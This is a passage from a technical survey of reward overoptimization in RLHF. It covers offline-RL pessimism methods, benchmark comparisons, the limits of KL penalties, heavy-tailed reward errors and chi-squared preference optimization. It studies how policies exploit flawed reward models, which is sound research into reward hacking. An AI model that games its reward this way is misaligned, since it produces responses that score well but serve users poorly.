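Comparing $y_1$ with $y_2$ reveals only the weight of the second feature, because both responses have the same value for the first. Evidence about the first feature comes only from the single comparison between $y_2$ and $y_3$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the worse response $y_2$ is preferred in that comparison 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted weight of the first feature is positive instead of −1, and $y_1$ looks best. Choosing $y_1$ loses one point compared with choosing $y_4$. The average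 loss therefore stays above 0.1 for every $n$, because more comparisons between $y_1$ and $y_2$ never correct the mistake.

Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic version scores each policy with the weights in a confidence region that rate it lowest, as AdvPO does. The penalty is large if the policy's responses differ from a reference response in features that rarely differed between the two responses in a compared pair.

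With $y_3$ as the reference response and 10,000 comparisons, the penalty on $y_1$ is about 100 times the penalty on $y_4$, because $y_1$, unlike $y_4$, depends on the poorly tested first feature. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$.

Restricting outputs to the data does poorly on the same example. The best response, $y_4$, never appears in a comparison, so the restriction excludes it. The restriction also excludes $y_3$ if the threshold is above one appearance in $n$ comparisons. Only $y_1$ and $y_2$, the two worst responses, then remain, and the loss is at least 1. The uncertainty penalty finds $y_4$ because comparisons of other responses measured the one feature that matters for it.

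But this holds only if rewards add up feature by feature. Suppose the second feature helped only in responses that also had the first, as an example helps only if the answer contains a claim to illustrate. The true reward of $y_4$ could then be very low while its penalty stayed small, and restricting outputs to tested responses would have protected better. Which remedy is safer therefore depends on whether features learned from some responses predict the quality of others.

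### Constraints, lowered values and ensembles

Much of the practical work uses D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour for simulated tasks. The tasks include making robots run, controlling a robotic hand, working in a kitchen, and steering a ball or a four-legged robot through a maze. The recordings come from policies of varying skill, hand-written programs and people, so researchers can compare methods on both good and bad data.

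One family of methods constrains the actions a policy can take. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), from Fujimoto and colleagues, trains a generative model to imitate the actions in the dataset. The model proposes several actions, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the method picks the one that the value function scores highest. This is close to best-of-n sampling, with a value function in place of a reward model. BEAR, from Kumar and colleagues, aims to rule out actions whose probability under the behaviour policy is below a threshold, while leaving the learned policy free to choose among the rest.

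Kumar and colleagues report that BCQ beat ordinary Q-learning on expert data but generally improved little on the behaviour policy, and that BEAR did better than BCQ when the data came from a mediocre policy. Both methods use several value networks. BEAR takes the lowest of their values, but the researchers found that the mean worked equally well. Penalizing disagreement among the networks seemed to add little once the constraint had removed unfamiliar actions.

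Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the estimated values of actions instead of restricting which actions are allowed. It adds a term to the training loss that lowers the values of actions in general and raises those of actions in the dataset. An action whose high value comes only from extrapolation loses its advantage, much as an unsupported high score does in the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues.

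Value ensembles train $N$ value networks and use the lowest of their estimates. SAC-N does only this. EDAC, which An and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds a term that pushes the networks to respond differently to changes in the action, so that their estimates differ more for unfamiliar actions. As with the minimum rule for reward models, a larger ensemble gives more cautious estimates. If the networks' errors were independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate would be on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean with 2 networks, 1.54 with 10, and 3.04 with 500. Going from 10 networks to 500 only about doubles the penalty, so adding networks is a compute-intensive way to be more cautious.

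Two other methods matter for the comparisons, implicit Q-learning (IQL) and ReBRAC. IQL evaluates only actions in the dataset. It learns which of these turned out better than usual and imitates them more strongly. ReBRAC penalizes the distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, both when it trains the policy and when it estimates values.

### What remains after equal tuning

Papers that introduce a method usually report results for its best settings, found by running many policies in the simulator. In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) object that this is no longer offline learning, and that scores from papers with different tuning budgets are not comparable. They gave each of ten methods a fixed range of settings and trained 20 policies per method on each of nine D4RL datasets. They then measured how good a policy a developer would get after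 a given number of test runs.

No method did well everywhere. ReBRAC had the best result at some tuning budget on five of the nine datasets and IQL on four. Both keep the policy near recorded actions, and neither needs a large ensemble. A version of ReBRAC with IQL's weighted imitation did better still, beating ReBRAC at every budget on six datasets and IQL on seven.

MOPO, the method most like an ensemble penalty on rewards, did poorly. It trains several models to simulate the environment and subtracts a multiple of their disagreement from the reward. On the datasets without running robots, MOPO and two related methods never ranked above sixth and never beat plain imitation. The algorithm that trains the policy also seems to have been a problem, since when Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's simulators but replaced that algorithm with ReBRAC, the combination beat the other simulator-based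 methods on six of the nine datasets.

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) reported a far larger comparison, testing ten methods on 114 datasets from Minari, the maintained successor to D4RL, with up to 200 settings per method and dataset. The methods included BCQ, CQL, IQL and ReBRAC, but no large value ensembles. The best-performing method depended on the kind of data.

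| Data | Leading method | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Ball in a maze; hand-written controllers | BCQ | Constrains actions |
| Running robots; data from trained agents | IQL (on average score) | Imitates better-than-usual actions |
| Four-legged robot in a maze; kitchen; human data | ACT | Imitates short sequences of actions |
| Robotic hand; data from imitating policies | Decision Transformer | Predicts actions from a desired total reward |
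| Atari video games | Filtered imitation | Copies only the best-scoring recordings |

ACT had the best overall result on robot tasks, although it does not use rewards. CQL came last on those tasks but third on Atari. Omi and colleagues reran the original CQL code on their datasets and got similar results, so an error in their own version is unlikely to explain CQL's performance. BCQ did poorly on Atari, whereas *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) had found it the best method there when the data came from a single behaviour policy.

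Such reversals are less surprising given how much the choice of datasets matters. When Omi and colleagues drew random sets of 12 robot datasets, about the size of an ordinary benchmark, 24% of the sets produced a different winner from the full collection. Results also varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of the combinations of method and dataset. If one family beats another on a dozen D4RL datasets, that is therefore weak evidence that it is better, especially if the researchers tuned their own method harder.

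The comparisons support only the modest conclusion that methods that stay near the recorded actions are strong baselines on many kinds of data, and that imitation is hard to beat when the recordings are good. Rashidinejad and colleagues describe a similar pattern in earlier work, where methods that constrain the policy did better on nearly expert data and methods that learn a cautious simulator did better on randomly collected data. Preference data usually come from a model that already writes competent answers, so they are closer to the nearly expert data.

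### What carries over to text

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and adding a token leads to exactly one next state. Fujimoto and colleagues proved that in finite problems with such deterministic transitions, a policy that stays within the dataset has no extrapolation error. Q-learning under that constraint does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any state in the dataset. This is the best theoretical argument for restricting a language model to its data, but two of its conditions fail. The proof assumes the recorded rewards are correct, whereas preference training infers rewards from noisy comparisons. The guarantee also covers only states in the dataset, which does not contain a user's new prompt.

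The reward usually comes once, after the full response. Both Zhu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues therefore treat a prompt as a state and a whole response as a single action, with no next state. The walking robot's runaway estimate has no counterpart in this setup, because developers fit the reward model to fixed labels rather than to its own earlier predictions. PPO does train a value function, but it uses fresh responses that the reward model has just scored, so training can correct the value function's errors about the proxy reward. Spurious correlation does carry over, because a search over many responses finds the ones that the reward model scores too highly.

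Kumar and colleagues had to approximate their constraint from samples because they did not know the behaviour policy. Developers can avoid this approximation if a known language model wrote the compared responses, because they can calculate the exact probability that model assigns to any new response.

Those probabilities are tiny, however, and this is where the theory fits text worst. Suppose the reference model gives each token in an ordinary 200-token response a probability of 90%. The probability of the whole response is $0.9^{200}$, or about 1 in 1.4 billion. A policy that always gives this response has a coverage coefficient of about 1.4 billion, so with 100,000 comparisons, a bound based on counting responses is too loose to be useful. The number of possible responses is a smaller obstacle because only its logarithm enters the bound. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the logarithm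 of the number of 200-token responses is about 2,300.

Any useful guarantee for text therefore has to let evidence about one response count for similar ones, as Zhu and colleagues do with features. Coverage then means that the comparisons have tested the features a policy relies on, even if no two responses are the same. But their guarantee assumes fixed features and a linear reward. For nonlinear rewards, their bound on the estimation error contains a term that does not vanish as the number of comparisons grows.

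## Why closeness to the reference model is not the same as support

Developers rarely impose an explicit support constraint on a language model. Most rely on the KL penalty, expecting that a policy close to the reference model will keep producing the kind of response the reward model learned from. But the penalty limits an average distance, and a policy can keep that average small while greatly increasing the probability of a few bad responses. The penalty also measures distance from the reference model, which may not have produced the preference data.

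### How the penalized policy spreads its probability

The policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\exp\big(\hat r(x,y)/\beta\big)\big]$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, a response with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability, which looks like a support constraint. In practice it excludes almost nothing, because a language model gives every possible string of tokens at least a tiny probability.

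For everything else, the formula sets a very loose limit. If the rewards for a prompt span a range of $R$ and the lowest is $r_{\min}$, then $Z(x)$ is at least $\exp(r_{\min}/\beta)$, so no response's probability can grow by more than a factor of $\exp(R/\beta)$. With $R = 2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 485 million.

Suppose the reference model produces one kind of bad response once per million responses. The reward model scores it 2, but its true reward is −1. Every other response has a learned and true reward of 0. The table shows the optimal policy at four penalty strengths, with the coverage coefficient calculated as if the reference model had produced the preference data.

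| $\beta$ | Share of bad responses | KL divergence (nats) | Coverage coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0007% | 0.00001 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | 0.19 | 465 |
| 0.15 | 38% | 4.6 | 146,000 |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 13.8 | 996,000 |

The bad response becomes the likely output within a narrow range of $\beta$, around $2/\log(1{,}000{,}000) \approx 0.145$. Halving the penalty from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a policy whose responses are nearly always fine into one whose responses are nearly always bad.

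The KL divergence can be small even when the coverage coefficient is large. At $\beta = 0.2$, the KL divergence is only 0.19 nats, about as much as best-of-2 sampling can produce, but the coverage coefficient is already 465. A policy that always gives a response with probability $q$ under the reference model has a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$ nats and a coverage coefficient of $1/q$. Because of the logarithm, the KL divergence penalizes very rare responses only lightly, which is why some researchers prefer the chi-squared divergence.

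Many runs use a much smaller $\beta$ than any in the table. Coste and colleagues used $\beta = 0.01$ with their ensembles, at which a one-point reward difference multiplies the relative probability of two responses by $e^{100}$, or about $10^{43}$. The optimal policy would then almost always give the highest-scoring response. If such a run ends with a sensible policy, that is at least partly because training stopped far from the optimum.

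### The error goes into the exponent

Monteiro Paes and colleagues work out what an imperfect reward costs under this formula. Write the reward model's error as $e = \hat r - r^*$. Because $\exp(\hat r/\beta) = \exp(r^*/\beta)\exp(e/\beta)$, the policy trained on the learned reward is the policy that the true reward would have produced, reweighted by $\exp(e/\beta)$. Their result for the loss of true reward can be written as

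$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}[r^*] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\hat r}}[r^*] = -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{r^*}}\!\left(r^*,\; \frac{e^{\,e(x,y)/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{r^*}}[e^{\,e(x,y)/\beta}]}\right)$$

where the $e$ at the base of each exponential is the usual constant. An error that is the same for every response cancels. The loss is positive when overrated responses tend to have low true reward.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues say the loss grows exponentially with the reward error and with $1/\beta$. This is true of the weights, and of the loss while bad responses are rare. In the example above, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bad response by about 22,000. But the loss cannot exceed the range of the true reward, so it levels off near 1 once nearly every response is bad.

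The same algebra lets a developer estimate the optimal policy's reward and KL divergence from reference-model samples, without training. About a thousand samples per prompt were usually enough in the experiments, though convergence was slower at small $\beta$. A one-in-a-million response would have a 1% chance of appearing among 10,000 samples, so the estimate can miss a response that would dominate the optimal policy's outputs.

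### When the errors have heavy tails

The example kept rewards within a fixed range. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study what happens when a few responses can have enormous errors. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $c$ eventually shrinks more slowly than $e^{-tc}$ for every positive $t$. When the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, $Z(x)$ is infinite at every $\beta$, and the penalized objective has no maximum.

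Their main theorem says that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model and has a finite mean, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$ some policy has an average learned reward above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$. The proof constructs one. It picks a high threshold $t$, raises the probability of rewards above $t$ to $c/t$, and scales down the rest. The average reward rises by about $c$ or more, because a reward of at least $t$ now arrives with probability $c/t$. The KL divergence is roughly

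$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\hat r > t)}$$

and heavy tails make this vanish as $t$ grows.

Suppose rewards under the reference model exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and a new policy raises that probability to $c/t$, with $c = 5$. At $t = 1{,}000$, the probability rises from one in a billion to 0.5%, and the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.07 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the divergence is about 0.00014 nats, yet the average reward still rises by more than 5. If the original probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 5 nats at either threshold.

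If the true reward has light tails, its average must approach its average under the reference model as the KL divergence goes to zero. In the heavy-tailed case, the learned reward can therefore rise without limit while the responses are, on average, no better than before. This part of the argument holds even if errors depend on quality.

Light-tailed errors are harmless if they are independent of the true reward. The factor $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$ then splits into one part for quality and one for error, so the policy selects for quality exactly as strongly as it would with a perfect reward model at the same $\beta$. Kwa and colleagues prove that in this case, if the true reward has no upper limit, its average under the policy grows without limit as $\beta$ goes to zero.

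Independence is a strong requirement, and being right on average is not enough to replace it. In one of their examples, the true reward is standard normal. The error has a variance of 4 for responses with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. The reward model is unbiased at every level of quality, but the highest scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large errors. As the selection threshold rises, the average true reward approaches 1 and goes no further. (The paper gives the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip, but the point stands.)

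Kwa and colleagues then checked whether real reward models' scores have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model based on Pythia and with the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

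Sampling gives little information about the extreme tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The best one they found was very improbable under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Ordinary selection could raise the reward far more at about the same divergence.

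So these two reward models probably did not meet the theorem's main condition. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a stronger search might find worse cases. The theorem also shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues do not expect training to lead to them in most cases. They attribute the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured to errors that depend on quality. A bounded reward rules out the theorem's worst case, but it does not prevent the takeover in the earlier table, where no reward was above 2.

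### Closeness to the wrong distribution

A reward model is reliable where it has seen comparisons, and these often come from an earlier model or from several models. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a limit on how far the learned reward can mislead about a policy's average quality:

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^*]\Big| \;\le\; \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{data}}}\big[(\hat r - r^*)^2\big]}$$

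The second factor is the reward model's typical error on responses like those it was trained on, and the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ determines how much that error can grow. The proof rewrites the policy's average error as an average over the data, weighted by $\pi/\pi_{\text{data}}$, and applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. The KL divergence from the reference model does not appear in this bound.

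A policy can be far from the reference model and still have good coverage. Suppose half the compared responses came from the reference model and half from a stronger model. A policy that learned to write exactly like the stronger model would have a coverage coefficient of at most 2, so the error could grow by at most 41%. But if the two models differ by half a nat per token, the policy would be 100 nats from the reference model over a 200-token response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the KL penalty would subtract 10 points from the policy's reward, even though the preference data covers its responses.

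A policy can also be close to the reference model but poorly supported by the data, for example when a developer reuses comparisons collected for an older model. Suppose the current reference model puts a table in 30% of its answers and the older model did so once in 100,000. Before training, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is zero, but its coverage coefficient is at least $0.3^2/0.00001 = 9{,}000$, so the error limit is about 95 times the error on the training data. A stronger KL penalty would hold the policy at 30% tables, although the reward model was trained on almost none.

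Users' prompts can also differ from those in the preference data. Tang and colleagues show that the coverage coefficient is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. If programming questions make up 20% of users' prompts but 0.1% of those in the preference data, the prompt factor is about 41, even if the policy never changes.

Some implementations weaken the penalty further by clipping the log-ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ at a threshold $\tau$ to reduce noise. A response whose log-ratio is far above $\tau$ then incurs the same penalty as one exactly at $\tau$. Tang and colleagues show that clipping introduces an error that sampling more responses does not remove.

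### What the penalty achieved in experiments

Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalties with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At the same KL divergence, the penalized runs reached no higher gold reward than the unpenalized ones. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty made the policy stop sooner but did not steer it towards better responses.

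The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given divergence, so it widened the gap between proxy and gold. This makes sense, since optimizing the penalized objective means getting as much proxy reward as possible per nat, regardless of where that reward is reliable. The researchers therefore set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to training settings.

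Stopping sooner can still help a lot. In Xu and colleagues' summarization runs, training against an ordinary reward model ruined the policy only when there was no penalty. But the developer must choose $\beta$ without seeing the gold reward, which is as hard as choosing when to stop.

PPO also implicitly penalizes moving away from a recent version of the policy. This limits the size of each step but does not keep the policy close to its starting point. Gao and colleagues observed less overoptimization with this implicit penalty than with an explicit one, and could not explain why.

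The training path also seems to matter. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two ways of relaxing the penalty. One periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. If every round converges, the policy after $i$ rounds is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(i\,\hat r/\beta)$. The other keeps the original reference model and lowers the penalty coefficient to $\beta/i$, which gives the same optimal policy. Lowering the coefficient worked better than keeping it fixed, and replacing the reference model worked better still. The researchers attribute this to each replacement keeping the policy near a region where the reward model had already proved reliable.

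In practice, training also falls well short of the best trade-off between reward and divergence. Monteiro Paes and colleagues computed that trade-off for Reddit summaries and for a safety task, then trained policies with PPO, GRPO and DPO after an extensive search for good settings. At every divergence tested, all three got substantially less reward than was possible. A large KL divergence may therefore reflect changes that don't increase the reward, which makes it an even poorer guide to whether the policy has left the region the data covers.

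### How much movement the data can justify

In the law of Aouad and colleagues, the KL budget $K$ and the number of comparisons $M$ limit the gain separately. The gain is at most $s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the true reward and $p$ is the share of responses relevant to a prompt. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2pM)$, a larger budget brings no further gain.

The limit from $K$ follows from a standard inequality that relates averages under two distributions. In the model, the reference model chooses responses without regard to their reward, so the reward of its response is normally distributed. For any $t > 0$, the inequality then gives

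$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\,s^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/s$, where it equals $s\sqrt{2K}$.

The data limit the gain because responses that nobody compared have only average expected reward, whatever score the reward model gives them. Any gain must come from compared responses that suit the prompt, and there are at most $2pM$ of these on average. The expected reward of the best one exceeds the mean by at most $\log(1+2pM)/t + ts^2/2$. This is the earlier expression with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$, so minimizing over $t$ gives the same square root with the same substitution.

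With 300,000 comparisons, the useful budget is 13.3 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt, 8.7 nats if 1% are, and 4.1 nats if 0.01% are. Nobody knows this fraction, $p$, for a real dataset, so the law is more useful for predicting how the budget should grow with more data than for setting its size.

Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. They choose about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, compare every pair, and give each uncompared response an average score. For large budgets, the resulting gain is at least about 71% of the upper limit. Noisy labels do not change the form of the law. A policy trained on this cautious reward levels off when the data runs out and never declines. The law therefore explains why there is a ceiling, but a decline requires a reward model that overrates responses on which it has little data.

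The researchers tested the law on best-of-n and on an approximation to the KL-optimal policy, which they made by reweighting 8,192 reference-model responses by $\exp(\hat r/\beta)$. The best gold reward followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ about equally well under both methods, though the fit was slightly looser for the largest proxy ($R^2$ of about 0.97). When labels were noiseless, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted significantly better than $\log M$ for the two larger of the three proxies. When simulated noise changed a third of the labels, the $R^2$ for the smallest proxy fell from 0.99 to about 0.95, and $\log M$ fitted marginally better.

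These fits support the shape of the law more than the reasoning behind it. The gold scores were skewed, not normal, for all four prompts whose distributions the researchers examined. Increasing $M$ also added training prompts, each with 300 comparisons. The 128 test prompts were all new, so the reward models could do well only through the kind of generalization that the proof rules out. The researchers did not test human labels or policies trained by reinforcement learning.

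### What current training recipes do

Several recent recipes have no KL penalty. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes removing the penalty as common practice. It says that doing so gives the policy more freedom and did not lead to overoptimization or instability. *MiMo* (2025), about a reasoning model, gives much the same reason. All five training runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), on an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters, also omit the penalty. They train only a small adapter and limit how much any one sample can change the policy.

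Memory limits can also be a reason to drop the penalty, which requires loading a second model. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without it because the policy and reference model did not both fit on the two graphics processors used. *Kevin* (2025), a project on writing code for graphics processors, added a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to stop the model from producing repetitive nonsense. The reward stopped improving, and limiting the size of each training update worked better.

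These recipes are mostly for tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics or code. A checker can have loopholes, but it does not become less accurate just because an answer is unlike earlier ones, so the main argument for staying near the reference model is weaker than with a learned reward. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) fits this explanation. It kept a KL term in a training stage that mixed checkable tasks with general ones scored by a language model, and found that the best strength varied by domain. For mathematics, a weak penalty or none could work better.

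The penalty also has uses unrelated to reward models, such as keeping a policy's answers varied. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tested this on a model with half a billion parameters, comparing the penalty with a method that retrains the model on its own earlier correct solutions. On PantryPlan, a planning task, a strong penalty of 0.3 preserved much more variety, and the model solved 82.5% of problems within eight attempts, against 79.7% with the other method. The initial model's plans were already varied, so staying close to it helped. On a mathematical task, the model solved only 20.7% of problems within eight attempts under the same penalty, against 81.6% with the other method.

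Results also depend on how the software estimates the divergence. The DeepSeek developers corrected a popular estimator that can give enormous weight to tokens that are much less likely under the policy than under the reference model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that subtracting the plain log-ratio from the reward worked best on the training tasks and on new ones. When the policy learned from responses written by its older versions, training was stable with this method and one other, but unstable without a penalty.

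A KL penalty does not correct a badly flawed reward. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for being certain of their answers, which tends to make responses shorter and more uniform until training collapses. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 slowed this process moderately.

Among these reports, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) has the most direct evidence on learned preference rewards. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, RLHF training could collapse early, and a KL penalty helped keep it stable. *Nemotron-Cascade* also reshaped the reward, because scores from a Bradley-Terry reward model have no upper limit. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without either measure, and leaving them out gave similar or slightly better results. The two experiments started from different policies, so the reward model's size may not be the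 only reason for the difference.

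## A penalty that tracks how far the reward can be trusted

The KL penalty depends on the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become, so a thousandfold increase adds only three times as much penalty as a tenfold one. The chi-squared divergence uses the ratio itself, so the thousandfold increase adds a hundred times as much. Huang and colleagues proposed it in 2024 as a remedy for overoptimization, partly because it is stricter and partly because it is almost the same quantity as the coverage coefficient, which limits how much less accurate a reward model can be on a new policy's responses than on its training data. Penalizing distance from the original policy can therefore substitute for penalizing uncertainty about the reward.

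### From distance to reward error

Huang and colleagues assume that the reference model wrote the compared responses, so that $\pi_{\text{data}} = \pi_{\text{ref}}$. They define the divergence as

$$D(\pi) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]$$

The average ratio under the reference model is 1, and the average squared ratio is the coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$. Multiplying out the square therefore gives $D = \tfrac12(C - 1)$, or $C = 1 + 2D$. Some papers define $D$ without the factor of one half, in which case $C = 1 + D$.

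Comparisons determine only differences in reward, so let $\delta$ be the reward model's error on the difference between a response $y$ and another response drawn from the reference model. Let $\epsilon$ be the root-mean-square size of that error when $y$ also comes from the reference model. For a new policy, the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument as in the bound of Tang and colleagues gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}|\delta| \le \sqrt{C(\pi)}\;\epsilon$$

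KL divergence gives no such limit. In the earlier example of a bad response that the reference model produces once in a million times, a policy only 0.19 nats from the reference model had coverage poor enough to multiply the error by 22.

The penalty follows from one more inequality. For any $\beta > 0$, $\sqrt{C}\,\epsilon$ is at most $\beta C/2 + \epsilon^2/(2\beta)$, and replacing $C$ with $1 + 2D$ gives

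$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \text{learned gain} - \beta D(\pi) - \left(\frac{\beta}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta}\right)$$

where both gains are over the reference model. The bracket is the same for every policy. Maximizing the learned reward minus $\beta D$ therefore maximizes a guaranteed minimum of the true gain, which is the pessimism of offline reinforcement learning.

For each response, the penalty subtracts an amount proportional to $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ from the reward. Unlike ensemble disagreement, this amount depends on the policy, so a rare response incurs no extra penalty as long as the policy keeps it rare. It also does not depend on the reward model, so it does not shrink, as disagreement does, when several reward models share a mistake.

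### The change to DPO

DPO works because the KL penalty ties each response's reward to its probability under the best policy. Other penalties do the same. If the penalty is $\beta$ times the average of $f(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ under the reference model, for a convex function $f$, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta f'\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right) + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

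For KL divergence, $f(z) = z\log z$, and $f'(z)$ is $\log z$ plus a constant, which cancels. For the chi-squared divergence, $f'(z) = z - 1$, so the formula would give poorly rated responses a negative probability. The true optimum sets their probability to zero, so the formula no longer relates their reward to their probability.

Huang and colleagues repair this by keeping the KL penalty and adding the chi-squared one to it. The derivative becomes $z + \log z$, and their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), is DPO with that one substitution:

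$$h(x,y) = \beta\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

The logarithm keeps every probability positive, and any positive weight on it gives the same guarantee.

The new term lowers the limit on how much more likely a response can become. Suppose rewards span a range of $R$. The ratios $z$ average 1 under the reference model, so some response has a ratio of at most 1, and its $z + \log z$ is also at most 1. The value of $z + \log z$ for the best-rated response can be at most $R/\beta$ higher, so it is at most $1 + R/\beta$. Hence no response can become more than $1 + R/\beta$ times as likely as under the reference model, whereas the limit under the KL penalty alone is $e^{R/\beta}$. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 11 with the new term and 22,026 without it.

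In the one-in-a-million example, the KL-penalized policy at $\beta = 0.1$ gives the bad response 99.8% of the time, while the χPO optimum gives it about 18 times in a million.

The same limit applies to good responses, and it is strict for text. A policy that makes no response more than 11 times as likely is at most $\log 11 = 2.4$ nats from the reference model. Over a 200-token response, that allows each token to become about 1.2% more likely on average. Making every token 10% more likely would make the response 190 million times as likely.

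Ratios of that size also make training unstable, so χPO clips the difference between the two $h$ values at twice the reward range. Huang and colleagues also analyse a version for ordinary reinforcement learning with a separate reward model. This version replaces the ratio in the penalty with $\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}} + \eta\pi)$, which never exceeds $1/\eta$. *SquareχPO* (2025) starts from the same $z + \log z$ formula and adapts χPO to private and corrupted labels.

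### What the theorem promises

For a plain chi-squared penalty on a learned reward, the proof is short. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy that maximizes the penalized reward, with coverage coefficient $\hat C$, and let $\pi^\dagger$ be any policy one would like to match, with coefficient $C^\dagger$. Each policy's learned reward is off by at most $\epsilon$ times the square root of its coefficient, and $\hat\pi$ does at least as well as $\pi^\dagger$ on the penalized reward. So the shortfall in true reward is at most

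$$\sqrt{C^\dagger}\,\epsilon + \beta D(\pi^\dagger) + \Big[\sqrt{\hat C}\,\epsilon - \beta D(\hat\pi)\Big] \;\le\; \sqrt{C^\dagger}\,\epsilon + \frac{\beta C^\dagger}{2} + \frac{\epsilon^2}{2\beta}$$

The square bracket contains the dangerous term, the error on the policy $\hat\pi$ that training finds. The penalty cancels this error up to a constant, however badly the data cover $\hat\pi$. With $\beta = \epsilon/\sqrt{C^\dagger}$, the total is $2\sqrt{C^\dagger}\,\epsilon$. This has the same form as the guarantee for lower confidence bounds, where the loss was at most twice the margin of the action to be matched.

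χPO has no separate reward model, but Huang and colleagues show that its policy maximizes the penalized objective for the reward that the policy itself implies. A similar argument then applies. With $N$ comparisons and a suitable $\beta$, the shortfall is at most of order

$$V e^{2R}\,\sqrt{\frac{C^\dagger\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$, where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the network can represent and $V$ limits how far apart the implied rewards of two responses can be.

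The theorem requires several things:

- People choose according to the Bradley-Terry model.
- Some setting of the network gives exactly the policy that would be optimal for the true reward under the mixed penalty.
- The implied rewards stay within $V$.
- Both responses in every pair come from the reference model.

The last condition often fails in practice, for example when developers reuse other models' responses. The bound is also numerically useless because the factor $e^{2R}$ is already 22,026 when rewards span 5 points, but Huang and colleagues regard an exponential factor as intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model.

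A developer also can't calculate the best $\beta$, because it depends on the coverage of the policy to be matched, which is unknown. Setting $\beta$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ doesn't require knowing the coverage, but the bound then grows with $C^\dagger$ instead of $\sqrt{C^\dagger}$.

Without the Bradley-Terry condition, people's preferences may not follow from a single score. They might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. There may then be no best response, and the natural goal is a policy that no rival beats on average. Huang and colleagues prove that good coverage of such a policy is not enough in this case. They construct two situations that no algorithm can distinguish well enough, however many comparisons from the reference model it uses, so every algorithm falls short by a fixed amount in at least one of them. Their iterative version of χPO has a guarantee for general preferences,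 but it also needs the data to cover a strong rival to the policy it learns.

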